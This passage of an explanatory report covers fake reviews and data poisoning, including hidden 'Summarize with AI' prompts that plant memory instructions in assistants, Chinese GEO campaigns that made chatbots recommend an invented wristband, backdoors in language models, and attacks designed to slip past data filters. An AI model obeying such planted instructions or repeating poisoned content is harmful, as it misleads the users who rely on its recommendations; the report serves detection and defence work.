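where "near" refers to hotels with a close competitor and "far" to the rest. If the figures were 12% and 8% for hotels with a competitor nearby, and 10% and 8% for isolated hotels, the estimate would be two percentage points. Subtracting the isolated hotels removes any general tendency of the open site's users to complain more. But the method can't identify a single false review. It would mislead if, say, hotels in crowded areas attracted guests who complained more on one site than on the other. It would also miss framing, because a rival who frames a hotel leaves five-star reviews.

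Current evidence suggests that fake engagement to promote a seller's own products is a much larger trade than fake engagement to attack rivals, and that attacks matter most where a few sellers compete closely and the platform punishes quickly. Nobody has published a reliable ratio between the two for Amazon or Taobao as a whole.

### Penalties, appeals and lawsuits

Platforms enforce most of the rules against fake engagement themselves, and whom they punish matters as much as how severely. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported that Amazon sued a Rhode Island man and his company in August 2022 for allegedly selling fake five-star feedback to merchants on its site. Amazon, which called the case a first, filed it in a state court in King County, Washington, and accused the defendants of deceiving its customers and damaging its brand for profit.

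Suing a supplier of fake feedback avoids much of the risk of punishing a framed seller, because Amazon has to prove that the supplier sold the feedback, not who ordered it. Shutting the supplier down doesn't hurt honest sellers, and it removes a source of fake feedback for both self-promoters and saboteurs. Lawsuits are slow, though, and other suppliers can take over the business.

Suspending a seller is faster, but a mistake harms the seller. In October 2025, Amazon introduced Seller Challenge, which lets some sellers contest a decision up to three times every six months after an ordinary appeal has failed, and promises a review within 48 hours. Sellers can use it only after Amazon has acted against them, so it wouldn't stop an attacker from sending more false complaints during the first appeal.

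The British seller's case also shows how an investigation can go wrong when complaints are reviewed separately from the buyers who sent them. The seller said he had spent hours documenting links between his competitor and the customers who complained. Amazon's forum representative replied that he had "almost zero ability" to help with buyers' conduct because he could see so little of it. A reviewer who sees only the complaints may conclude that the seller is offering counterfeits. If the reviewer could also see that the same few accounts sent all the complaints, they could suspect sabotage and suspend those accounts instead of the seller.

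Between 2020 and 2024, Amazon's Counterfeit Crimes Unit sued more than 21,000 people and organisations or referred them to prosecutors. Detecting fake customers who accuse honest sellers of counterfeiting requires a different kind of investigation from pursuing counterfeiters, because the fake complaints look like the evidence that the unit depends on.

Competition authorities have also begun to examine automated controls on marketplaces. In February 2026, Germany's Bundeskartellamt prohibited Amazon from using certain algorithms to control sellers' prices and ordered it to give up €59 million. PPC Land suggests the decision establishes that a competition authority can review an automated system that determines which sellers may trade. That would matter to a seller whose rival had manipulated such a system to harm them, although the decision itself doesn't cover false complaints or reviews.

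## Cases of marketers planting content for AI assistants

Some shoppers now ask an AI assistant what to buy instead of comparing reviews on a marketplace. Marketers have responded by planting text in assistants' memory or on web pages that assistants are likely to fetch. Nearly all the documented attempts promote a product, and few people have measured whether they work for long.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

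In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant stores that instruction, it will treat the instruction as the user's preference. Somebody who clicks an accounting firm's button in March could then get a biased answer about accountants in May.

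Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind ("over 50" elsewhere in their report) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained a complete sales pitch. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plugins.

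The true number of companies is probably higher, because the review covered only links that people sent by email. Microsoft says every prompt contained a command to remember something, but the search query it published for other security teams looks for words such as "remember" and "trusted". If its own researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed prompts with different wording.

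The report documents attempts, but not how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether anyone's later recommendations changed. According to Microsoft, results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Users can usually find and delete the stored note.

### The wristband that didn't exist

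A company can reach people who have never visited its site by publishing pages that AI assistants fetch. In China this has become a trade called generative engine optimisation (GEO). A GEO provider finds out what customers ask chatbots and which sites the chatbots cite, publishes articles on those sites, and then asks the chatbots again to see whether they mention the client. If the articles are accurate, this is ordinary publicity.

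On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed a test of planted content on its annual consumer rights programme. An industry insider bought GEO software on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement" sensors. The software wrote more than ten articles with imaginary customers and ratings. The business journalist 陈 (2026) gives the fullest timeline in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*. The insider first published two articles and asked a chatbot about the wristband by name. He then published 11 articles over three days (eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review) and asked for recommendations without naming the wristband. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, merges the two stages and reports that the chatbots recommended the wristband "within hours".

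The Chinese news site The Paper had published similar tests the day before. Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026) summarises them. The Paper's reporter paid a provider 100 yuan (about $15) to promote an invented cosmetic surgery clinic, and also asked for help with an unlicensed heart supplement company.

| Planted subject | Question | Time taken | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-9 wristband | What is the Apollo-9 like? | Two hours | One chatbot repeated the invented features |
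| Apollo-9 wristband | Which health wristband should I buy? | Three days | Two chatbots ranked it near the top |
| Cosmetic clinic | Which clinics in one district of Wuxi are reliable? | Half a day | One chatbot put it first |
| Supplement company | Which supplement brands are recommended? | Under four hours | One chatbot ranked it above By-Health and Swisse |

Searches for the Apollo-9 by name were easy to influence because, as with Google's "hiybbprqag", no genuine page competed with the planted ones. Requests for any good wristband are harder to influence because real manufacturers and reviewers have written about wristbands. The clinic had to beat competitors in only one district, and its provider said the same job would take about a week in Shanghai.

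Since neither the wristband nor the clinic existed, a single recommendation is enough to show that planted text reached the answer. It doesn't show how many customers would see it, because chatbots answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot names a product in a share p of its answers, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a recommendation, five attempts would produce at least one 67% of the time. 陈 doesn't say how many chatbots the insider tried or how often he asked. A Chinese industry standard from September 2026 calls for at least 30 runs before anyone reports a result, according to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*.

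### Why the speed points to retrieval

Developers need weeks or months to collect text, train a large model and prepare it for release, so an article can't change a model's parameters within hours of being published. The chatbots in the Chinese tests almost certainly found the planted pages by searching the web when they received the question. Those tests therefore involve retrieval, whereas Microsoft's buttons target memory, and none of these cases shows a change in a trained model.

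Sellers' accounts of their work are also consistent with retrieval. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* reports that one seller told CCTV he had to keep publishing articles because the chatbots' results changed every week. A preference stored in the model's parameters should have lasted at least until the next version.

A tester could ask the same question with web search switched off. If the model then has no information about the Apollo-9, its earlier answer relied on the pages. But nobody can repeat CCTV's test exactly because, as Thanh Niên's *Vụ 'đầu độc AI' gây phẫn nộ ở Trung Quốc* notes, the broadcast didn't name the chatbots.

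ByteDance said that the practice had not affected its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said that it had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if Alibaba is right, that may not help its users much, since a model with sound parameters can still repeat a false article it has just fetched. 世界新聞網's *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* also quotes DeepSeek as accepting that such content could influence it "as an AI model", which suggests that the quote came from the chatbot and not from the company.

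The method also works on non-Chinese chatbots. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security firm Lasso Security influenced AI-generated answers by manipulating public web content, without compromising the models.

### What sellers promise, and what a fine costs

Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one provider quoted 3,600 yuan ($522) per quarter for a single keyword and promised results within seven working days. Another told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform, according to the China Media Project. That provider can't keep its guarantee to four clients who compete over the same question. The owner of the software used in the Apollo-9 test said that every business was poisoning AI while hoping that others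 would not.

Nobody seems to know how large the trade is. Thanh Niên cites an estimate of $36 million for GEO services in 2025, while Lv cites one of $5.1 billion for China alone, about 140 times as much. The two research firms behind these estimates presumably counted very different things.

The broadcast led to the removal of the software's social media accounts, but the trade continued. In June, the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报's investigation *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the publicity had made GEO better known. Providers had stopped advertising that they could influence a chatbot's answers and were instead saying that they could make its knowledge of a brand more accurate.

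China had no rules specific to GEO when the programme aired. The market regulator had already made AI-generated advertising a priority for 2026, in January according to 陈 and in March according to Search Engine Journal. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, written by lawyers, suggests that existing laws on advertising, competition and consumer protection could cover most of the practice.

Local regulators in Beijing and Shenzhen have since each fined one provider 50,000 yuan, according to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*. The Beijing firm, fined in June, had invented its own market share and customer renewal rate. The Shenzhen firm, whose fine became public in October, had tested chatbots to learn what they would cite and posted made-up industry ratings on social platforms. At the price Lv reports, each fine equals the quarterly fee for about 14 keywords.

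These cases were easier to prove than an attack on an AI service would be. 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition law specialists at Nankai University, write in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a regulator can punish false advertising without showing that any chatbot cited it. To prove that a provider disrupted a chatbot's operation, the regulator would need to connect the articles to changes in the chatbot's answers, and one bad answer wouldn't be enough. They add that deleting the original articles may not end the effect, because a chatbot can still fetch any copies on other sites.

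Under the advertising industry's standard, issued in September, providers should not promise "absolute control of model output". The standard is voluntary, and its force depends on clients writing it into contracts.

By August, listed Chinese companies were meeting GEO vendors before earnings announcements to shape what chatbots would tell investors, according to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global report. The vendors charged about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guaranteed that 80% to 90% of investors who asked about a company's earnings would see the preferred version. Nobody has published a test of that guarantee. According to the same summary, Tencent had added several layers of filtering to its chatbot, Yuanbao, and Alibaba was trying out a fact-checking feature in Qwen.

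### Does planted content reach later models?

Caixin's summary cites Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment as confirmation that GEO is dangerous. But that experiment concerned training data, so it is weak evidence about pages that a chatbot fetches. No published study seems to have traced a GEO article from a website into a training set and then into a model's answers.

Planted articles could enter training data because they stay on public websites where crawlers can collect them. According to documents 陈 obtained from two leading GEO firms, the sources that chatbots cited were concentrated on platforms such as Toutiao, Sohu and Bilibili, where almost anyone can publish. A developer who trains a model on text from these platforms may include advertising for thousands of products without noticing.

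If the insider had kept up his pace of 11 articles every three days, he would have published about 1,300 in a year. Assuming 500 tokens per article, that is roughly 670,000 tokens of potential training data, slightly more than the lowest dose Graf and colleagues gave their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning removed most of that dose's effect. The comparison also overstates the marketer's likely influence, because it assumes that every article is crawled and passes the filters, and because commercial models train on far more text than that model did.

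The Apollo-9 would now be a poor test of whether a model has learned from the planted reviews, because news reports around the world have named it. A future model that recognises the name may have learned it from coverage of the hoax. An invented product that nobody had publicised would be a much better test.

The same difficulty applies to political claims from the Pravda Network, the Russian-linked websites whose material, according to Hershkovitz, got into Wikipedia. If a chatbot repeats one of the network's claims and cites one of its pages, it probably found the claim through web search. If it repeats the claim with web search off, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from Wikipedia or a newspaper that quoted the claim to refute it. Counting false claims in chatbot answers can therefore measure exposure to propaganda, but it isn't enough to show that anyone has poisoned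 a model.

### Is anyone using this against rivals?

The supplement company in The Paper's test overtook two real brands, but the test involved no false claims about either. The passage on "competitor sabotage" in Microsoft's report describes a hypothetical assistant that favours one invoicing service over equally good alternatives. Both are cases of promotion, which usually moves competitors down the list as a side effect.

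According to Caixin's summary, vendors also plant damaging information about their clients' competitors, but it names neither an attacker nor a victim. Some GEO firms offer to bury criticism of a client under favourable articles. 陈 heard this from a provider that presented itself as law-abiding. Burying criticism may mislead customers, but it isn't an attack on a rival.

Western marketers have similar worries. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, published by July 2026, the head of a search marketing agency describes how a competitor could pay for posts on forums, review sites and comparison pages to make a brand look worse in AI answers. Another executive thinks rivals can't do much to lower a brand's position in ChatGPT but "can definitely trash your reputation". A third thinks such attacks are much harder than people assume, at least against established brands, because AI systems combine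 many sources. All three run firms that sell marketing or research services, and none identifies an actual attack.

If few pages mention a small firm, a handful of planted complaints could make up most of what an assistant retrieves when a customer asks whether the firm is honest. Clients of Digiday's sources have responded to planted content by publishing more about their own products and by correcting false claims in forum threads, so that an assistant that retrieves the thread will also find the correction.

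No public report seems to document one company damaging a named rival by planting content for AI assistants. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a paid complaint can look just like one from an unhappy customer. But firms also have reason not to blame a competitor too quickly, since an assistant can evidently produce damaging falsehoods about a company without a rival's involvement. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false AI-generated answers. According to UTS (2026), Google's summary had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams when users added the word "scam" to the publishers' names, which Google's own autocomplete had suggested.

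Most people the police catch spreading false stories about companies may not be rivals either. 第一财经's *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频 多人因编造涉企谣言被罚* (2026) lists 14 such cases that China's Ministry of Public Security published in August 2026. The police attributed ten to a wish for attention and four to venting, and described none as an attempt to influence a chatbot. Several of the false stories claimed that a company was paying people to smear its competitors.

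## How well filters find false data and fake accounts

A platform can seldom tell whether a rival, a prankster or a paid worker supplied a false record, but it can try to remove the record before it affects a ranking or a model. Some filters examine each record on its own and remove those that look unusual. Others look for accounts that act together. A developer can also test a finished model for behaviour that false data may have introduced. All of these methods miss some fakes and mistakenly flag some genuine users or data.

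### Outlier tests on single records

Suppose a firm trains a spam filter on emails that people have labelled as spam or ordinary mail. It counts the words in each email, which turns the email into a long list of numbers x. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe five ways to look for false examples in such data. The simplest averages the lists for each label y to get a typical email, μ_y, and scores every email by its distance from the average for its label:

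s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

An email labelled as ordinary mail gets a high score if its words are nothing like those of ordinary mail. The firm deletes the highest-scoring emails, say 5% of each class, and trains on the rest.

The other four filters differ only in how they score emails. One measures distance along the line between the two class averages, because differences in that direction best separate spam from ordinary mail. Another trains a first model on all the data and removes the emails the model fits badly. The third removes emails that don't follow the dataset's main patterns of word use, and the fourth removes emails that lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

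In a recommender system, the records to examine are users. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* tested a detector that calculates several statistics from each user's ratings. One of them is

RDMA_u = (1/n_u) Σ |r_ui − r̄_i| / c_i

where n_u is the number of items user u has rated, r_ui is the user's rating of item i, r̄_i is the item's average rating and c_i is the number of ratings it has. Giving five stars to a blender that averages three stars from ten ratings adds 2/10 to the sum. The same disagreement about a kettle with 1,000 ratings adds only 2/1,000. Fake users who promote an obscure item therefore tend to score high.

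The researchers trained a classifier on such statistics for 300 real and 300 fake users, then applied it to a small MovieLens dataset with about 940 real users. A second step counted how many of the suspicious users had given each item the highest rating. If more than four had, the detector treated the item as the target of an attack and flagged those users.

The detector missed at most 4% of the fake users when their profiles were hand-made, and it flagged fewer than 0.1% of real users. When the fakes used the paper's own optimised profiles, it missed 23% to 38% of them and flagged almost 13% of real users. When the attacker added 47 fake users, or 5%, the detector caught about 36 of them and removed about 120 real users. The remaining fakes still raised the target's hit ratio from 0.25% to 0.67%. With 0.5% fake users, the hit ratio reached only 0.30%.

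The defender had an advantage in this test because the researchers trained a separate detector on examples of each attack. A platform has no examples of an attack it hasn't noticed. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues make this criticism of detectors trained on known attacks in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*. Wang and colleagues describe how attackers on recommender systems moved to more sophisticated methods after their fixed methods became predictable.

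### Gibberish and plausible lies

Developers of language models can score text by its perplexity, the measure of improbability that Souly and colleagues used in the 250-document experiment. Suppose a poisoned page contains 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 650 random tokens with a perplexity of 50,000. Perplexity averages logarithms, so the whole page scores

exp( (200 ln 20 + 650 ln 50,000) / 850 ) ≈ 7,900

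A filter that rejects every page with a perplexity above 1,000 would easily catch this page. But a page falsely claiming that a rival's kettle leaks after a month has about the same perplexity as an honest page about a kettle that does leak, so the filter can't tell them apart. If the developer lowers the limit, the filter will start to remove poems, parts lists and pages in rare languages, and may still miss the false claim.

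The same limit explains why most false claims survived the rewriting step in Graf and colleagues' test and why most of Poison Fountain's faulty code passed a published filter. Both steps are meant to improve the quality of text or code, and a false statement can still be well written.

Checking a claim about a product requires outside evidence, such as agreement among independent websites or a test of the product. There may be little such evidence for a small firm's product.

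### Accounts that act together

Someone who sells likes has to serve many customers by a deadline with a limited number of accounts. These accounts therefore tend to like the same pages at about the same time, even if each account looks ordinary on its own. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a filter built for Facebook that uses this pattern. The filter searches for groups of at least n accounts that liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling within a set period, such as a week. The period can start on a different date for each page, and an account can belong to a group even if it missed a few of the pages.

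Many strangers may like a band's page on the evening the band appears on television, but it's much less likely that the same people will also like several unrelated pages together in other weeks.

An observer can't be certain whether a like is sincere, so Beutel and colleagues checked groups of accounts instead. They investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the filter had caught in February 2013 and found that all of them involved deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In most of the others, malicious browser extensions had produced likes from real people's accounts. Closing those accounts would have punished the victims. Facebook instead removed some of the accounts' recent likes and stopped them from liking pages for a month.

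Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the method to logins, photo uploads and other actions. Their system, SynchroTrap, matches two accounts' actions if they involve the same target or internet address and happen within a short time of each other, such as an hour. It measures the similarity of accounts A and B by

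similarity = matched actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

If two accounts each perform ten actions in a week and eight of them match, they share 8 of 12 distinct actions, a similarity of 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts that are similar enough, gathers the linked accounts into groups, and discards small groups. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts because almost every account in groups above that size was malicious.

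In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected random samples by hand and confirmed 99.0% of the accounts flagged for liking pages and 99.7% of those flagged for following people on Instagram. Facebook's other tools had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap flagged for page likes, Instagram follows and logins, where Cao and colleagues could make the comparison. These checks give little indication of how many fakes SynchroTrap missed, because nobody had a complete list.

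*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) applies the CopyCatch method to the stars that users give projects on GitHub. The study looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which every project had received at least 25 of the group's stars within 30 days. It also flagged accounts that had starred one project and done almost nothing else. The two rules together found six million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

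Many of these stars belonged to popular projects that had probably not bought any. He and colleagues infer that fake accounts star such projects to look more normal. They therefore kept only projects that had a month in which suspected fakes numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of the new stars, and where suspected fakes came to more than 10% of all the stars the project had ever received. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

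To estimate how much their filter had missed, He and colleagues checked it against a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. The filter had found 81% of the campaign's 847 projects and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. The evidence about false alarms was only indirect. About 90% of the flagged projects and 57% of the flagged accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% and 4% of random samples. But GitHub may have deleted many of the projects for spreading malware, whether or not their stars were fake. The team says its evidence alone wouldn't justify punishing anybody, and that even a list that was 99% correct would include about 180 innocent projects.

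The best way to get known fakes is to buy them, as the NATO team did. The team's test shows which fakes the platforms' defences missed, but not how many honest users they flagged.

Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms*, measured how often a simple group filter missed fake accounts and how often it flagged normal ones. In 2014 they created empty Facebook pages that asked visitors not to like them, and ordered likes from four sellers. They treated the accounts that delivered these likes as fake and used 1,408 randomly chosen accounts as a sample of normal users. Their filter divided the accounts into two groups by the pages they had liked.

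Three of the sellers had delivered their likes in bursts. The filter caught at least 99% of those sellers' accounts and wrongly flagged 2% to 12% of the normal ones. The fourth seller had delivered its likes gradually, and its accounts also liked popular pages. The filter flagged all of that seller's accounts, but also 97% of the normal users. Ikram and colleagues conclude that Facebook's own tools had the same weakness, but their filter ignored the timing of likes, which is central to both CopyCatch and SynchroTrap.

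Examining what the accounts posted worked better. Sellers' accounts wrote shorter posts with a less varied vocabulary and shared other people's material more often. A classifier trained on these features found at least 93% of the fakes, and at least 99% of the accounts it flagged were fake. Language models have since made it easy to write varied posts, so these features may be less useful now.

In *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched for groups in recommender data. They linked items through shared visits and ratings and looked for suspicious parts of the resulting network, without assuming a particular kind of attack. They name the scarcity of evidence from real platforms as one obstacle to better detection.

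### Testing the finished model

A developer who suspects that false data got past the filters can test the trained model. To find a backdoor, the developer looks for a trigger t that changes the model's behaviour on many ordinary prompts x:

max over t of the average of D( output for x with t, output for x )

Here D measures how different the two outputs are. For a gibberish backdoor, it could be the rise in perplexity.

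A developer can't test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. The developer can narrow the search by calculating which small changes to a candidate increase D, or by starting with unusual phrases that recur in the training data. A backdoor is easier to find this way if it also responds to phrases that resemble its trigger. However, further training on clean text can remove those accidental responses first, as it did in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments.

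Some backdoors also work so rarely that a single test will probably miss them. With one of Hu and colleagues' triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the planted command in only 1.8% of attempts. Even a developer who had guessed that trigger would need about 165 attempts, each with a fresh prompt, for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

The choice of D matters just as much, because a developer who measures only gibberish won't notice a model that recommends one brand of kettle in fluent prose. The developer can look for such a bias without searching for triggers, by asking about each brand by name. But Parikh found that models can acquire such preferences without any known attack, so the developer needs a baseline for comparing the answers.

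A developer rarely has a large language model known to be free of poisoned data for comparison, and training another one without a suspect source is expensive. A shop can more easily retrain its recommender without the suspicious accounts and check which items drop in its recommendations. Comparing a new model with the previous version is cheaper still, but it reveals only what changed between the two.

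Other methods use the trained neural network to look for poison in its training data. They record the network's internal values for each example, then remove examples whose values differ markedly from the rest. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal (2022)* points out that these methods still assume that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones.

### When nearly all the data is honest

Suppose that 1% of a platform's 10 million accounts are fake. A detector that removes 90% of the fake accounts and 1% of the honest ones will remove 90,000 fake accounts and 99,000 honest ones. It classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly, but just over half of the accounts it removes are honest.

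In general, if a share p of accounts are fake and the detector flags a share t of the fakes and a share f of honest users, then

share of flags that are correct = p t / [ p t + (1 − p) f ]

Experiments often use similar numbers of real and fake accounts, which makes this share look much better than it would be on a real platform. The table shows what the error rates from the recommender and Facebook tests would mean if only 1% of accounts were fake.

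| Test | Fakes caught | Honest users flagged | Correct flags if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, hand-made bandwagon profiles | 99% | 0.08% | 93% |
| Recommender, optimised profiles | 77% | 13% | 6% |
| Facebook likes in bursts, best result | 99% | 2% | 39% |
| Facebook likes in bursts, worst result | Almost 100% | 12% | 8% |
| Facebook likes delivered gradually | 100% | 97% | 1% |

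In a 2023 test by Yu and colleagues on Taobao, 93% of the clicks their detector flagged were fake. That share would also be lower on a site with less fraud. About 15% of the labelled links in their dataset were fraudulent. If their test had the same mix, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.3% of honest links, and only 43% of its flags would be correct on a site where 1% of links were fraudulent.

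Facebook's staff measured SynchroTrap's 99% differently, among accounts the system had flagged on the live site. If 1% of the 730,000 accounts flagged for page likes were honest, the system made about 7,300 mistakes. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, so the false-alarm rate was about 0.001%. The system kept the rate this low by ignoring small groups and requiring close similarity between accounts, which must have let some fakes through.

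A platform can also run a second test on the accounts that fail the first. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, 81,000 fakes and only 990 honest users will fail both. In practice the errors are seldom independent, since an honest person with unusual habits may fail both tests for the same reason.

What happens to flagged accounts matters too. Facebook sent suspicious accounts a puzzle or a text-message check, which an honest user could pass. Some attackers also passed, and SynchroTrap caught 5% to 15% of the flagged accounts more than once. Heavier penalties stop more fakes but do more harm to honest users who are flagged, including sellers whose rivals have bought fake reviews to frame them.

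Poisoned text can be far rarer than fake accounts. If 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of good documents will remove about a million of them. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned ones, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents will be poisoned. Reviewing the flagged documents at one minute each would take one person more than eight working years.

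But a developer can often delete the million documents without reading them. Leaving out a web page doesn't hurt anyone the way closing an account does, and the filters in Graf and colleagues' test already rejected more than 94% of pages. Losing another 1% would matter mainly if the filter removed a disproportionate share of one kind of text, such as pages in a small language.

Nor does the filter have to catch every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so removing 60% of the 250 would probably have been enough to stop it. The attacker could respond by supplying more. If the filter catches a share t of poisoned documents, getting 250 through takes

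250 / (1 − t)

documents, or 2,500 if the filter catches 90%. This calculation assumes that each document has a separate chance of getting through. If the attacker writes them all in the same way, the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

### Attackers who know the filter

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker designs false data with the filter in mind. Their attacker looks for the false records that do the most damage to the trained model while scoring below the filter's limit. In their notation, the attacker solves

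max L_test(θ̂), subject to every false record lying in F

where θ̂ stands for the parameters of the model trained on the real and false records, L_test is its error on test data, and F is the set of records the filter accepts.

Filters that compare a record with its neighbours can miss a tight cluster of false records, even one far from all the genuine data, because the false records are one another's neighbours. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, since a few false records barely move the average. But they still accept a wide range of records, and the attacker can choose the most harmful ones within that range.

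Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not limit the attacker for two common types of linear classifier. If the set F is fixed and has no gaps or hollows, the attacker can repeat just two false records, one for each class, and get any result that many different false records would produce.

One study tested attacks designed to get past outlier filters against five such filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. With false data equal to 3% of the genuine data, the attacks raised the error on a spam dataset from 3% to 24% and on a set of film reviews from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed. A filter that performs well against those older attacks may therefore give its operator false confidence.

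The attacker in these experiments knew the genuine training data, the test data and the training method, which a competitor usually wouldn't. A 3% share of a web-scale corpus would be enormous. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the attack raised their overall error, which an operator would probably notice. The false emails were lists of word counts that didn't have to form sentences, so a human reader might have spotted them at once.

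The usual argument for a filter that attackers can avoid is that it can still be worthwhile if avoiding it makes an attack weaker or more expensive. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with a filter that looks for 20 accounts liking the same five pages, with the likes on each page falling within a week (these are not Facebook's real limits). An attacker with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on the first four pages. On every further page, the attacker could add only 19 likes a week without creating a suspicious group, however many accounts they owned. This limit applies only to the simplest strategy, and finding the best one involves a graph theory problem posed in 1951 that nobody has solved in general.

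Cao and colleagues calculated a similar limit for SynchroTrap on how many accounts could act on one target without detection. For a week divided into 168 hours, the limit is the number of ways to choose 84 of those hours, or about 10⁴⁹, which is too high to constrain anyone in practice. They argue more convincingly that an attacker who spreads the same number of likes over more time or more internet addresses has higher costs and may miss the customer's deadline.

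Prices in the 2014 purchase test are consistent with this. The seller that delivered gradually charged $190 for 1,000 American likes, while the others charged $60 to $95. It delivered only 621, so each cost about 31 cents, compared with 6 cents from the cheapest seller. A month later, Facebook had closed just one of the gradual seller's accounts. The higher price may not reflect stealth alone, since another seller delivered so few likes that each cost almost as much.

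Very small attacks may avoid group filters without trying to. *IndirectAD* used ten fake users on its Books dataset, fewer than the minimum group size of 50 in the GitHub study or 200 at Facebook. On a very large service, the same share of users would easily form a group large enough to detect. But someone promoting an obscure product may need only a few dozen fake users. A platform could look for smaller groups, but it would then flag more families, school classes and fan clubs whose members like the same things on the same day.

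## What robust training guarantees and what it costs

Robust training limits how far false data can change the result, since filters will not keep all of it out. A few methods come with a proof of how much false data they can withstand.

### Averages that resist a minority

Suppose a kettle has 100 honest ratings of 4, and a rival adds 10 false ratings of 1. The mean falls from 4 to

(100 × 4 + 10 × 1) / 110 ≈ 3.73

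The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, stays at 4 and would still be 4 with 99 false ratings. With 100, the middle falls between a 1 and a 4, and with 101 the median drops to 1. So the median fails once half of the ratings are false.

If fewer than half of the ratings are false, they can't push the median outside the range of the honest ones, but they can move it within that range. Suppose 51 buyers give a kettle 5 stars and 49 give it 4, so the median is 5. Adding three false 1-star ratings lowers the median to 4, while the mean falls only from 4.51 to 4.41.

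An honest minority also has no effect on the median. If 60 buyers give a kettle 5 stars and 40 give it 1 star because it leaks, the median is still 5. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops, say, the highest and lowest 10% of ratings and averages the rest. It would give the leaking kettle 3.5, but it starts to fail once more than 10% of the ratings are false.

### Training many models and letting them vote

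*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies the same idea to a whole training set. It divides the training records into k parts, trains one model on each part, and takes the majority answer of the k models for every new input.

A record's contents alone determine which part it goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. If the choice depended on the record's position in a list, one added record could shift all the later ones into different parts. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the records and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.

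Adding or removing one record therefore changes one part and at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If 50 models vote 32 to 18, seven such switches produce a tie at 25. If ties go to the original winner, no seven added or removed records can change the answer. If ties go to the runner-up, the guarantee covers six, which leave the vote at 26 to 24 or better. In general, the certificate is

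⌊ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2 ⌋

where t is 0 if the winner wins ties and 1 if it loses them, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The guarantee holds regardless of what the false records contain or how much the attacker knows. Editing an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, so a certificate that covers seven added or removed records covers only three edited ones.

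A developer can calculate the certificate from data that already contains poison. If the certificate is seven and no more than seven records are false additions, the models would have given the same answer without them. The answer may still be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the false records didn't change it.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). In the table, "certified changes" is the number of training images that can be added or removed with half of the test images still certain to get the right label.

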